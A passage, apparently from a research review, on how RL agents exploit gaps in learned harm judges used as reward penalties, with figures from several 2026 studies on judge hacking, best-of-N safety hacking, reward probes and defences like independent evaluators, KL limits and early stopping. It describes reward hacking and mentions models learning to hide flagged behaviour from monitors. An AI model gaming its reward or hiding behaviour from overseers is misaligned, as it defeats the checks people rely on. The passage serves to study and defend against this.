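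The absolute amounts of missed harm are uncertain. Two people labelled 200 answers from the end of two runs, and they often disagreed with each other. Among answers that Jev had confidently passed but the main measuring judge had marked as unsafe or controversial, they classed only 13.3% as harmful.

The test was also mild because a harmful answer earned no task reward and a refusal could earn the maximum score. In a game where the harmful shortcut earns 10 points, the agent has a much stronger incentive to find harmful actions that the prior misses.

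A more accurate judge seems to be harder to game. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares 12 combinations of model and judge, in which the judges scored answers for correctness rather than harm. Models tended to exploit a judge less deeply when its area under the ROC curve was larger. The rank correlation was −0.69, though the uncertainty range runs from −0.94 to −0.14. Training on the judges' verdicts did not detectably improve the models' accuracy on new questions.

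Li and Shi argue that when a learned judge replaces a checkable rule, agents game the judge instead. Their results show that a learned judge can be a poor reward, but are weak evidence of gaming. In their customer-service test, models trained on the judge's penalties committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for those trained on the fixed rule. Li and Shi blame the judge's false alarms, and training with a frozen copy of the judge did no better. Gaming would instead mean that the judge's verdicts improved while real violations continued.

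In simulated airline service, the judge predicted failed attempts much better than fixed rules did. On a combined measure of catching failures and avoiding false alarms, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the rules. But when the judge supplied the training reward, the model's task reward went from 0.01 to 0.00. It rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 with task reward alone.

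Li and Shi also found a weakness in their judge that an agent could exploit. The judge passed nearly every case in which an agent overwrote a file without reading it first, even when the prompt included the rule against this, and larger judges did no better. These errors are therefore highly correlated. A program that records which files the agent has read catches every such violation, but many moral harms have no equivalent check.

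### A prior in the reward or at the moment of choice

When the prior is part of the reward, every update can make the agent more likely to do harm that the prior doesn't penalise. An agent that writes its own actions can then drift towards kinds of action that the designer never tested. If the designer adds the prior only after training, the agent can't adapt to it, so it can do unpenalised harm only through actions it already proposes.

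Policy shaping during training offers less protection than this suggests, because the agent still learns from the results of its choices. It seldom tries the shortcuts that the prior detects. When it tries one that the prior misses, it earns 10 points and raises that action's Q-value. If the set of actions is fixed and λ is large, it ends up taking the same missed shortcut as an agent whose reward includes the penalty.

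Choosing among many candidates can also amplify misses without any learning. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that samples N answers, removes those that a safety filter rejects and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Let ε be the probability that a sampled answer is harmful but passes the filter. If such answers always outrank the harmless ones, the system returns one with probability

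1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε = 1%, this is 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500.

Harmful answers did not outrank harmless ones so consistently in practice. The researchers sampled up to 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that a separate classifier judged harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model and the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%. The risk therefore depends both on how much harm gets through the filter and on whether the task reward favours it. The rise of 4.3 percentage points is much smaller than the rise from 8% to 82% in Khursheed and colleagues' training, but that experiment had a deliberate gap and differs in many other ways.

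### Probing the reward with known harms

A designer can look for gaps before training by checking how much reward known harmful actions would receive. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, use such a probe for a different problem, in which a company trains language models on reward functions supplied by customers, and some of those functions reward harm. In a group of 24 answers, the company replaces six with answers known to be harmful and calculates

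δ = average reward of the harmful answers − average reward of the model's own answers

If δ is zero or more, the company reverses the sign of the rewards before the model learns from them. This lowered the average harmfulness score from 49.7 to 14.5 across three agent tasks mixed with harmful requests, and left task accuracy almost unchanged.

The same probe can test r − λh, but an average can hide the shortcuts that the prior misses. Suppose the prior detects 18 of the 20 shortcuts. After the penalty, each detected shortcut earns 0 and each missed one earns 10, so the average is (18 × 0 + 2 × 10)/20 = 1. The harmless route earns 4, so δ = 1 − 4 = −3 and the reward passes the test, although an agent can still earn 10 by taking a missed shortcut. The designer should instead compare the harmless route with the harmful action that earns the most. Even then, the test covers only harms that somebody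 thought to include.

If the probe finds several gaps, the order in which they are closed matters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, blocking the loophole with the highest judge error rate did not change which one the model exploited first. Blocking the one that scored highest on the combined measure delayed exploitation and moved it to another loophole.

### Defences during training

The designer can't tell from the harm score alone whether an agent is gaming it, so they need a separate measure of harm that is never used in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an evaluator, a large model called only during evaluation, which also counts needless refusals and generic answers as gaming. One evaluator may not be enough, because evaluators can disagree. In Lee and colleagues' runs with WildGuard, one judge used for measurement flagged 310 late answers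 as confidently missed harm, but the other labelled only 18 of them unsafe. If the designer uses an evaluator to choose among many trained agents, they may pick one whose harm the evaluator misses. An evaluator added to the reward is no longer independent, and earlier work cited by Khursheed and colleagues found that penalising behaviour a monitor flags can teach a model to hide it.

Using several priors in the reward helps if they miss different things. If two priors each miss 10% of the shortcuts independently, both miss 1%, and the chance of missing at least one of 20 shortcuts falls from 88% with one prior to 18% with both. Lee and colleagues measured a much larger overlap. Llama Guard 3, another open judge, missed 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses, compared with about three if the errors were independent. If half of the misses are shared, both priors miss 5% of the shortcuts, and the chance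 of missing at least one of 20 is still 64%. Stronger judges may not help much, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten confident misses that the human labels marked as harmful. However, these cases were borderline, and the two human labellers never agreed that any one of them was harmful.

Retraining the prior on the agent's own actions targets the error the agent is currently exploiting. In the example with 20 shortcuts, people label the missed shortcut, the designer retrains the prior, and the agent moves to the next one the prior misses. The prior misses two shortcuts on average, so a few rounds could fix them all if retraining creates no new misses. But the agent has to do the harm before anyone can label it. Safe RLHF included this kind of retraining alongside other changes, so the effect of retraining alone is unknown.

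A limit on drift keeps the agent close to its starting policy. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound for answers that pass the safety filter. If a share κ of these is harmful under the starting policy, the share after selection is at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

where C is 1 if selection changes nothing and grows as it concentrates on fewer answers. With κ = 2% and C = 2, harm can rise to at most 16%, however many candidates the system samples. The limit doesn't remove the original 2%, and it can prevent improvement. With the reward model that favoured safer answers, selection with limited drift returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% without the limit. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

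Early stopping means ending training when the separate measure of harm starts to rise, even if the harm score is still falling. The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments supports early stopping, but real measurements are noisy. Lee and colleagues found that saved copies of a model from the same run often differed more than models trained with different rewards, so a designer should check several copies before deciding that harm has risen. The checks also need to be frequent, because Khursheed and colleagues' ordinary model took only 60 steps to reach 82%.
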